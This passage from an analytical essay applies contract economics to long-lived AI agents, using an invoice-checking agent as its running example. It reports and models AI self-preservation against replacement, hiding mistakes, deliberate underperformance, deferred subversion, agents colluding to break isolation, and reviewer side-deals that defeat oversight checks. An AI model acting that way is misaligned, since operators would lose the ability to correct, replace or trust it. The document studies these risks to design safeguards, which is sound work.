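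Requiring sellers to charge only for the treatment they had provided didn't help either. In theory, it should have doubled the market's total income from 12 to 24, because buyers would choose a seller who charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. Both prices leave the seller a profit of 1, so the seller gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment. But the simulated buyers looked at how low the prices were and ignored what they implied about the seller's incentives.

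Under liability, every buyer entered the market because the rules forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of removing the option to leave the problem unsolved. It doesn't test whether the fear of paying damages makes sellers careful, and Erlei and Meub didn't test liability in repeated markets.

### Promises among coding agents

In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) studied promises in a setting closer to office work. Five coding agents worked on separate programming tasks but shared one computer to run their code. They bid for time on it with a budget of credits, could exchange private messages, and voted on who went first. Language models then classified what the agents wrote in each round of bargaining.

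With memory, agents running on GLM-5.3 formed coalitions in 27% of rounds, traded favours in 18%, showed loyalty to a coalition in 6%, and showed concern for their reputation in 6%. Without memory, all four figures were 0%. The figures with memory are the same as those for a single task, so recall within one task seems to be enough to produce these behaviours.

The prompt may have caused part of this difference. It told agents without a history not to act as though anyone had said something earlier, and it told agents with a history that it was a rich source of information about what persuades others. An agent without memory could still have offered a favour in a later round, but the classifiers detected no such offers.

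Memory wasn't sufficient either. Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 often showed this kind of behavior, but the other four models, which were older or cheaper, showed almost none. One agent kept a costly promise, reasoning that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". But such arrangements tended to give way to bidding wars as runs went on. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether the arrangements helped the agents as a group.

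### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies used different lengths of history. Kumar and colleagues compared some memory with none, and Tewolde and colleagues mostly showed agents three rounds of history. Liu and colleagues found that cooperation usually rose over that range and fell only with longer histories.

The content of the history also matters. A long record of cooperation supported cooperation even when the researchers had invented that record. The decline therefore came from the defections in the real record, not from its length alone. An invoice agent that reads two years of disputes may respond differently from one that reads two years of clean batches.

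The choice of game can affect cooperation more than the choice of model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see 80 past rounds, but hardly at all in the Trust Game. The studies also used different models. Liu and colleagues tested only openly available models, several of them small, so the decline they found may not occur in the leading models of 2026.

The studies also differed in what they measured and what behavior their prompts encouraged. Liu and colleagues counted cooperative actions, while Kumar and colleagues mainly classified what agents wrote, and an agent may write about loyalty without acting on it. One prompt asked agents to seek long-term reward, and another told them to decide mainly by price.

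The weak effect of reputation in the simulated markets is unsurprising, because buyers and sellers knew that round 16 was the last, so self-interested sellers had no reason to build a reputation. Erlei and Meub predicted no effect for this reason, although they note that reputation helped more reliably in experiments with people.

### Do the agents respond to the future?

An agent may cooperate because it expects a later benefit, or because its training text contains many stories in which cooperation is rewarded. To distinguish these, researchers would have to change the agent's future and keep the rest of its prompt the same.

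Tewolde and colleagues came closest to testing whether agents take the future into account when they varied the probability of another round in the Prisoner's Dilemma between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Cooperation with a fixed partner hardly changed, but this doesn't show that the agents ignored the future, because cooperation is sustainable at all three values. Defecting against a cooperative partner gains 1 in the current round and can lose 1 in every later round, so cooperation is sustainable whenever the probability is at least 0.5. A value below that threshold, such as 0.3, would have been more informative. With changing partners, cooperation was higher when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what concern for the future would produce.

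The rise from 0.07 in a single round to 0.59 in repeated play is better evidence, but repetition changes two things at once, because agents see the past and also expect more rounds. Liu and colleagues tested the expectation alone by promising more rounds but showing no history, and most models then rarely cooperated in the Public Goods and Trust Games. This is sensible, since a partner who recalls nothing can't return a favour. The missing comparison is one in which agents see a cooperative history but are told that no more rounds will follow. An agent that cares about its future payoffs should then defect, while one that imitates the history should keep cooperating.

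The same test would help to interpret a result from Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned Mistral-7B on long-term reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds in view, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to nearly 100% in that game, and from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, which was not part of this training. They see this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate. If it still cooperated in an announced last round, its stated long-term reasoning would not be guiding its choices.

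Researchers could leave the coding agents' memory in place and tell them they will never meet again. Offers to return a favour and concessions made for reputation should then disappear. In the simulated markets, researchers could compare markets that have a known last round with markets that end at random. Erlei and Meub found that cheating was stable across rounds, whereas sellers who valued their reputation would probably start honestly and cheat towards the end.

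A group of models can also become more cooperative without any agent looking ahead. Tewolde and colleagues simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned more. When models played repeatedly with the same partner, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99, because selection favoured models whose behaviour already suited repeated play.

### What a perfect file leaves out

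Memory can supply two of the four parts of the effective discount factor, recognition and recall. In the earlier example, the four parts multiplied to 0.54. A file that made recognition and recall perfect would raise the discount factor to about 0.86, well above the level the relational contract requires. But if patience is 0, the discount factor stays at 0 however good the file is.

A memory store also doesn't make a name harder to replace, because an operator can delete a bad history along with the account or copy a good one into ten new accounts. This is part of what Hu and colleagues mean by detachable memory.

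A file can also outlast the policy that produced it. Suppose an invoice agent's file shows twelve clean batches, and the operator then replaces the model. The new model can read that its predecessor always phoned suppliers about changed bank details, but its own weights may make it approve more quickly. It might imitate the careful work recorded there, much as the models in the repeated games followed a cooperative history. It might equally follow a mistaken or corrupted entry. The firm can find out how the new model will behave only by testing it with the old file.

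## Risks that come with long-lived agents

An agent that works carefully in order to keep its position also has a reason to stop anyone from taking that position away. A better memory or a longer time in the position strengthens both motives.

### Something to protect

The firm in the earlier example pays in advance and replaces its invoice agent after any month with an overpayment. Carelessness saves the agent 10 but raises the probability of replacement by 0.5, so the agent works carefully only if the present value to it of keeping its position is at least 20.

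Even careful work fails one month in ten, and the agent may discover its own overpayment before the firm does. If it reports the mistake, it loses its position, and with it at least 20. If it has an even chance of hiding the mistake successfully, hiding it is worth at least 10, as much as the effort of a month's careful checking. The threat of replacement can't deter the agent from hiding the mistake, because it would also be replaced for reporting it.

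The firm could be more lenient towards mistakes that the agent reports. Suppose it always replaces an agent that it catches hiding a mistake, but replaces only half of those that report one. If it discovers half of all hidden mistakes, the agent no longer gains by hiding them. But a mistake is now only half as dangerous to the agent, so the position must be worth 40 to keep it careful. The agent then has twice as much to protect when the operator wants to replace it for some other reason, such as the release of a better model.

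There is some evidence that models resist replacement. Claude Opus 4 often did so in Anthropic's tests, even when its successor had the same values. Rauba and colleagues also cite 2025 simulations by Lynch and colleagues, in which models from across the industry misbehaved when they were threatened with replacement or when their goals conflicted with the organisation's. Either condition was enough, so removing the threat alone would not have made the models safe. These scenarios were artificial, and an operator can't infer from them how often an invoice agent would do anything similar.

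There is less evidence of hidden failures. In Su's 240 runs with real language models, agents falsely claimed success in at most 1.7% of runs in any condition. But these were short tasks with outside checks, and Su expects false claims to matter more in longer work where the agent controls its own reporting. An invoice agent that keeps its own memory store does this kind of work.

### Su's safeguards

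Su recognises that rewarding an agent with continued operation makes termination costly to it, and that a capable policy could learn to protect itself. The proposed system has four safeguards:

- The agent's authority rises in steps. It starts by reading files, then drafts documents, sends messages, and runs code or uses paid services. At the top level it can spend money, sign or delete things, but only with approval for each act. A verified incident costs it a level.
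- Several independent checks test its work at random, and none relies on its own report.
- The operator can reset the agent's memory and tenure cheaply, without negotiating, and the system records each reset.
- Payment depends on verified results in the outside world, never on the agent's account of its internal state.

Su adds that designers should separately require corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts correction and shutdown.

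The steps limit the damage a new agent can do. They help less later, because the agents with the most authority also have the most to lose. Easy resets help the operator go through with a replacement and may leave the agent less time to interfere, but they don't reduce what the agent loses.

Su also derives a limit of (1 − s)ᴷ on the share of claimed successes that can be false, where each of K independent checks catches a false claim with probability s. But this formula gives the share of false claims that escape detection, and the share of accepted claims that are false can be higher. With three checks that each catch half of false claims, the formula gives 12.5%. Suppose a careless agent reports 100 batches as clean when only 40 are, and loses only the payment when caught. The checks miss 7.5 of its 60 false reports on average, so the firm accepts 47.5 reports, of which about 16% are false.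 The formula also requires the checks to be independent, and three reviewers that run on the same model may well miss the same fraud.

Su concedes that the system limits only how far an agent can game its reviews. If the reviews measure the wrong thing, a more responsive agent will pursue it more effectively. The simulation also didn't test the safeguards against resistance, because the simulated agent could choose its effort and make false claims but couldn't oppose a reset. Tenure barely improved results in the simulation, so an operator in the same situation would be taking on this risk for almost no benefit.

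### The case for short lives

One could instead treat short lives and easy replacement as a safeguard. An instance that ends with its batch has no position to defend. It can't save favours for later, and if it misreads a supplier's letter, the mistake ends with the run unless someone records it. The operator can replace the model at any time without losing anything it had learned.

A firm that uses short-lived agents gives up incentives that depend on the agent's future, but it can still motivate an outside company that runs them, because that company wants next year's contract. If the model responds to a bonus within its run, the firm can also pay for verified results. A long-lived agent is therefore most useful when checking is expensive and no operator is accountable for mistakes. But in that situation, nobody may be able to stop an agent that protects itself.

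A short-lived agent can still have goals that extend beyond its run. An instance with such a goal can leave notes for its successors, as an early version of Claude Opus 4 did in tests. Each new instance also has to relearn the suppliers' habits, so most firms will probably want to save at least some of that knowledge. Once they do, the agent is no longer entirely short-lived.

### Side deals between agents

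A firm might use a second agent to review the first one's work. Jean Tirole studied the human version of this arrangement in a 1986 model with an employer, a supervisor and a worker. The supervisor and the worker can agree to hide from the employer what the supervisor has seen. To prevent this, the employer may have to make honest reporting worth more to the supervisor than any bribe from the worker.

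No court will enforce such an agreement, so it has to satisfy the same condition as an honest relational contract: the temptation to break it can't exceed δ/(1−δ) times the joint gain from keeping it. Suppose the invoice agent skips the delivery notes and the reviewing agent approves its batches unread, which together saves them 10 a month in effort. The firm pays the reviewer 5 for reporting the invoice agent. The side deal holds if

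5 ≤ δ/(1−δ) × 10,

so δ has to be at least 1/3. The honest bargain over careful invoice work needed a δ of 0.5. If both relationships are equally durable, any that lasts long enough to support the honest bargain also supports the side deal. Shortening the agents' lives can't solve this, because a δ below 1/3 would end the honest bargain too.

The figure of 1/3 assumes that the agents can divide their savings freely. If the reviewer gets only half the savings, it compares 5 today with 5 a month, so it needs a δ of 0.5. Agents without money may find it hard to compensate each other, though the coding agents in Kumar and colleagues' experiment did trade favours over computer time.

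The firm could break the side deal by paying more for reports, but at a δ of 0.95 it would have to pay more than 190, and a reward that large would tempt the reviewer to invent misconduct.

Changing the reviewer is more promising, because both agents keep their relationship with the firm but any given pair meets less often. Suppose the firm draws the reviewer at random each month from a pool of n. At a δ of 0.95, a saving of 10 in every future month is worth 190 today, so the savings from future meetings with one particular reviewer are worth 190/n. The reward of 5 breaks the side deal only if the pool has at least 39 reviewers. Even in a pool that large, the side deal survives if the reviewers share a memory store, because an agent that cheats one of them can then lose the cooperation of all.

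Instances that end after one batch and know nothing of each other can't exchange promises of this sort, but short-lived agents can still collude. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during a security evaluation in July 2026 found a way to communicate and cooperated in breaking its rules, some of them at a risk to their own tasks. Agents that already share an aim don't need promises of later favours to cooperate, so an operator that wants to prevent collusion has to make sure they are actually isolated.

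### Hiding ability

Human careers distort behaviour even when workers aren't lazy. In the ratchet effect, for example, an able worker holds back so that the employer won't raise the target.

Suppose checking 100 invoices takes effort worth 10 for an ordinary agent and 5 for an able one, and the firm pays 10 per hundred. An able agent that checks 100 a month looks ordinary and keeps a surplus of 5. If it checks 200, it earns a surplus of 10 that month but reveals its ability, and from then on the firm pays it only enough to cover its effort. Hiding its ability every month is worth 5/(1 − δ), where δ is its discount factor. This exceeds 10 when δ is above 0.5, so the able agent then hides its ability, whereas an agent with no future would check all 200.

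The firm could avoid this by promising not to lower the rate, if the agent believed the promise. Malcomson (2012), in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Persistent Private Information*, shows that the problem is harder to solve when courts can't enforce the required effort. No relational contract can get every agent to reveal its exact ability if the relationship can't support fully efficient effort and the two sides will later make the best of whatever they then know. The principal can at best sort agents into bands and treat everyone in a band alike. Malcomson compares these bands to pay grades and to Toyota's small number of supplier categories.

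An AI model can hide its ability less easily than a person can, because firms can test the model on old invoices and one copy's results show what every copy can do. An agent could more easily hide what it has learned on the job, such as a quick way to spot one supplier's errors, because that knowledge may exist only in its memory store.

This distortion has the most evidence in AI of those described here. In tests that Apollo Research published in 2024, some models deliberately did worse at arithmetic after reading that good results would lead to the skill being removed. The setting was artificial, and the models were avoiding a loss of ability rather than a higher workload. The tests show that a model can hold back when good results would have bad consequences for it, but not that agents do so in ordinary work to keep their targets low.

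### Managing what others believe

Career concerns can also change how much risk an agent takes. Holmström pointed out that a manager's projects reveal her ability, so she may choose them for their effect on her reputation.

Suppose an operator replaces any model whose estimated reliability falls below 0.80. A model at 0.85 can use a familiar checking method, which leaves the estimate unchanged, or a new one, which is equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.1. The familiar method is certain to keep the model in service, but the new one has an even chance of getting it replaced. The model would avoid the new method even if that method caught more fraud on average. A model at 0.75 has the opposite incentive, because only the new method could raise its estimate above 0.80. An operator that watches average results might not notice either problem.

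An agent can also avoid the right action because it would make the agent look bad. Ely and Välimäki showed this in 2003 with the example of a car mechanic. Customers fear a type of mechanic who replaces every engine, whether or not it needs replacing. An honest mechanic who replaces an engine looks more like that type, so she may recommend a tune-up even when the car needs a new engine. If customers foresee this, they stop coming.

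An invoice agent has a similar problem if the firm fears agents that hold up payments unnecessarily. Suppose the firm thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is obstructive and holds every doubtful payment, while a sensible agent should hold half of them. After two holds in a row, the chance that the agent is obstructive rises to about 31%. If the firm replaces agents above 30%, a sensible agent that has held the first payment will let the second through to avoid being replaced, even when it suspects fraud.

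In Ely and Välimäki's model each customer comes only once, but Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, find a related failure between two long-lived parties. Their agent wants to stay employed for as long as possible, and only the agent knows whether it is able. An able agent sometimes has a sound idea, sometimes a risky one and sometimes none, while a bad agent never has a useful idea. Because a success proves ability and a failure does the agent no direct harm, an able agent is tempted to try its risky ideas too.

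For example, suppose a firm pays 5 a month for an agent that searches old invoices for fraud. An able agent has a sound lead in 20% of months. In 50% of months it has a risky lead, which is right one time in ten. Finding a fraud is worth 100 to the firm, and a false accusation costs it 300. If the firm knew the agent was able, the agent would not need to prove its ability and could follow only its sound leads. The firm would gain 15 a month, worth 300 in total at a δ of 0.95.

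Now suppose the firm is only 99% sure. The agent needs a success to prove itself, so it follows its risky leads as well. Even if one success made the agent perfectly behaved from then on, the firm would expect to lose about 43 on a one-month trial. Deb and colleagues prove that the firm then never hires the agent, as long as an agent that proves itself can expect some further work. A longer trial doesn't help, because the firm must eventually give up on an agent that finds nothing, and the agent will follow risky leads in the last month before that. The firm therefore stops a month earlier, and the same reasoning applies to the new last month. The result holds whatever the agent's discount factor, so even a slight wish to stay employed is enough to prevent hiring.

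The relationship can work if both sides expect it to end once the agent has proved itself. A success then earns no further work, so the agent has no reason to gamble. Deb and colleagues use this to argue that term limits can improve policy because they force even politicians who have proved to be good to leave.

The argument depends on the agent's actions taking no effort. An agent that doesn't mind which leads it follows can be harmless even with no future work ahead of it. But checking invoices carefully takes effort, and a known last month removes the reward for it. A term limit therefore suits an agent that proposes risky projects better than one that does routine checks.

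Both the risk-taking problem and the refusal to do the right thing are still only theoretical for AI agents. An operator could test for the second by telling an agent that the firm recently replaced other agents for holding too many payments, then checking whether it lets through an invoice that plainly should be queried.

### Whether good conduct lasts

Suppose honest work gains an agent 10 a month, or 200 in total at a δ of 0.95. While the agent only drafts payments, it can gain just 20 by cheating, so it stays honest. If the firm then lets it release payments and it can take 500 at once, it cheats. Until then, its record matches that of an agent that would never cheat, much as in the earlier model of an agent that imitates a reliable one.

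Past conduct is therefore least informative as a basis for promotion when the new position offers much larger temptations. The firm can require approval for large payments, so that the agent can never take more than 200 at a time. Su's top level of authority works this way.

AI safety researchers call one version of this "deferred subversion", where a model behaves well now so that it can pursue other goals later. Rauba and colleagues argue that economists already have a theory of such behaviour in their work on agents that hide information from a principal.

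An agent can also become less reliable without planning to. A false or malicious entry in a memory store can mislead every later instance that reads it, so the harm may last for months.

Experience on the job can change what an agent writes about its work. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (2026), researchers told models that they were "Worker C" in a team of four and had them summarise a technical document. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied four things:

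- The manager either accepted the work quickly with clear feedback or rejected adequate work for five or six rounds without explaining why.
- Pay was equal, or it was unequal because of performance, a coin flip or a rule that favoured a human-operated system.
- The manager was either respectful or curt.
- Half the models learned that poor workers might be "shut down and replaced", and the rest heard nothing about consequences.

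Afterwards each model rated political statements from 1 to 7. Models that had faced repeated rejections expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, and their ratings changed most on the statement that society needs radical restructuring. How the manager treated and paid them made no big difference. Sonnet 4.5 also became more supportive of redistribution, labour unions and fair treatment of AI models by their developers, but the other two models did not.

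The shifts were only about 2% to 5% of the scale, or at most around a third of a point. Sonnet's shift was 0.6 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider a medium to large effect. These figures imply that Sonnet's answers varied by only about half a point from run to run, so even a small shift is large when measured in standard deviations.

Another 320 sessions tested whether the change would carry over to new instances. Models wrote a note for a future instance that would work in a different setting, and new instances read these notes before doing the easier version of the job. On average, instances that read notes written after repeated rejections still expressed more radical views than those that read notes written after the easier work. The notes rarely mentioned politics, so a filter for political content would probably have missed them.

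The researchers describe the models as playing a role that fits the situation, and they found signs that some models knew they were in a study. They measured opinions but did not test whether the models worked less carefully. They plan to examine that later. For an invoice agent, a more useful experiment would be to reject its queries for a month without explanation and then count how many delivery notes it opened.

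### When the firm needs the agent

After two years, an invoice agent may have learned which supplier always rounds up and which sends duplicate bills every December. If that information exists only in the agent's memory store, in a form other agents can't use well, the firm loses it when it replaces the agent.

Suppose replacing an agent would cost the firm 36 in errors while the new agent learned what the old one knew. If the old agent becomes slightly less careful and costs the firm x a month, the firm loses 20x in total at a δ of 0.95. It will keep the agent as long as x is below 1.8. If replacement costs 240, the firm will tolerate a loss of up to 12 a month, which is everything it gained from careful work. An agent whose policy favored keeping its position would therefore have a reason to write notes that only it could follow. If an outside company controls the memory store, that company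 can also exploit the firm's cost of replacement by raising its price.

Although dependence makes a firm's threats less credible, it also has a benefit. A firm that can't easily replace the agent loses more by breaking a promise to it, so the agent has better grounds to expect its bonus.

### Comparing designs

An operator can limit an agent's term, rotate the agents that work together, keep the memory store under the principal's control, or give each agent a separate store. Each choice lowers some risks and raises others.

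| Design | Risks it lowers | Risks it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Limited terms | Resistance to replacement, dependence, gambling to win a longer stay | Careless work near a known end, loss of experience |
| Rotation | Side deals, reliance on one reviewer's judgement | Mistakes by agents that don't know the work |
| Memory held by the principal | Dependence, harmful notes that nobody reads | False records of what the principal paid |
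| Separate memory for each agent | Spread of false entries and attitudes, side deals across a pool | Dependence on each agent, repeated mistakes |

Ending a limited term at random avoids the unravelling that a known end date causes. But a δ high enough to sustain the honest bargain is also high enough to sustain the side deal, so the operator would still need rotation or isolation.

Agents in a rotation should not be able to read one another's notes about past partners, but they need the same information about suppliers. The firm could keep a shared file of supplier facts and a separate file for each agent's other notes. Someone would have to approve entries in the shared file, because an error there would reach every agent.

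If the firm holds all the files, it no longer depends on any one agent's notes, and it can read the files before a new instance does. But reading them takes time, and strict editing may remove lessons that make the agents useful. The agents' notes can stay with the firm, though an outside party would still have to keep the record of bonuses.
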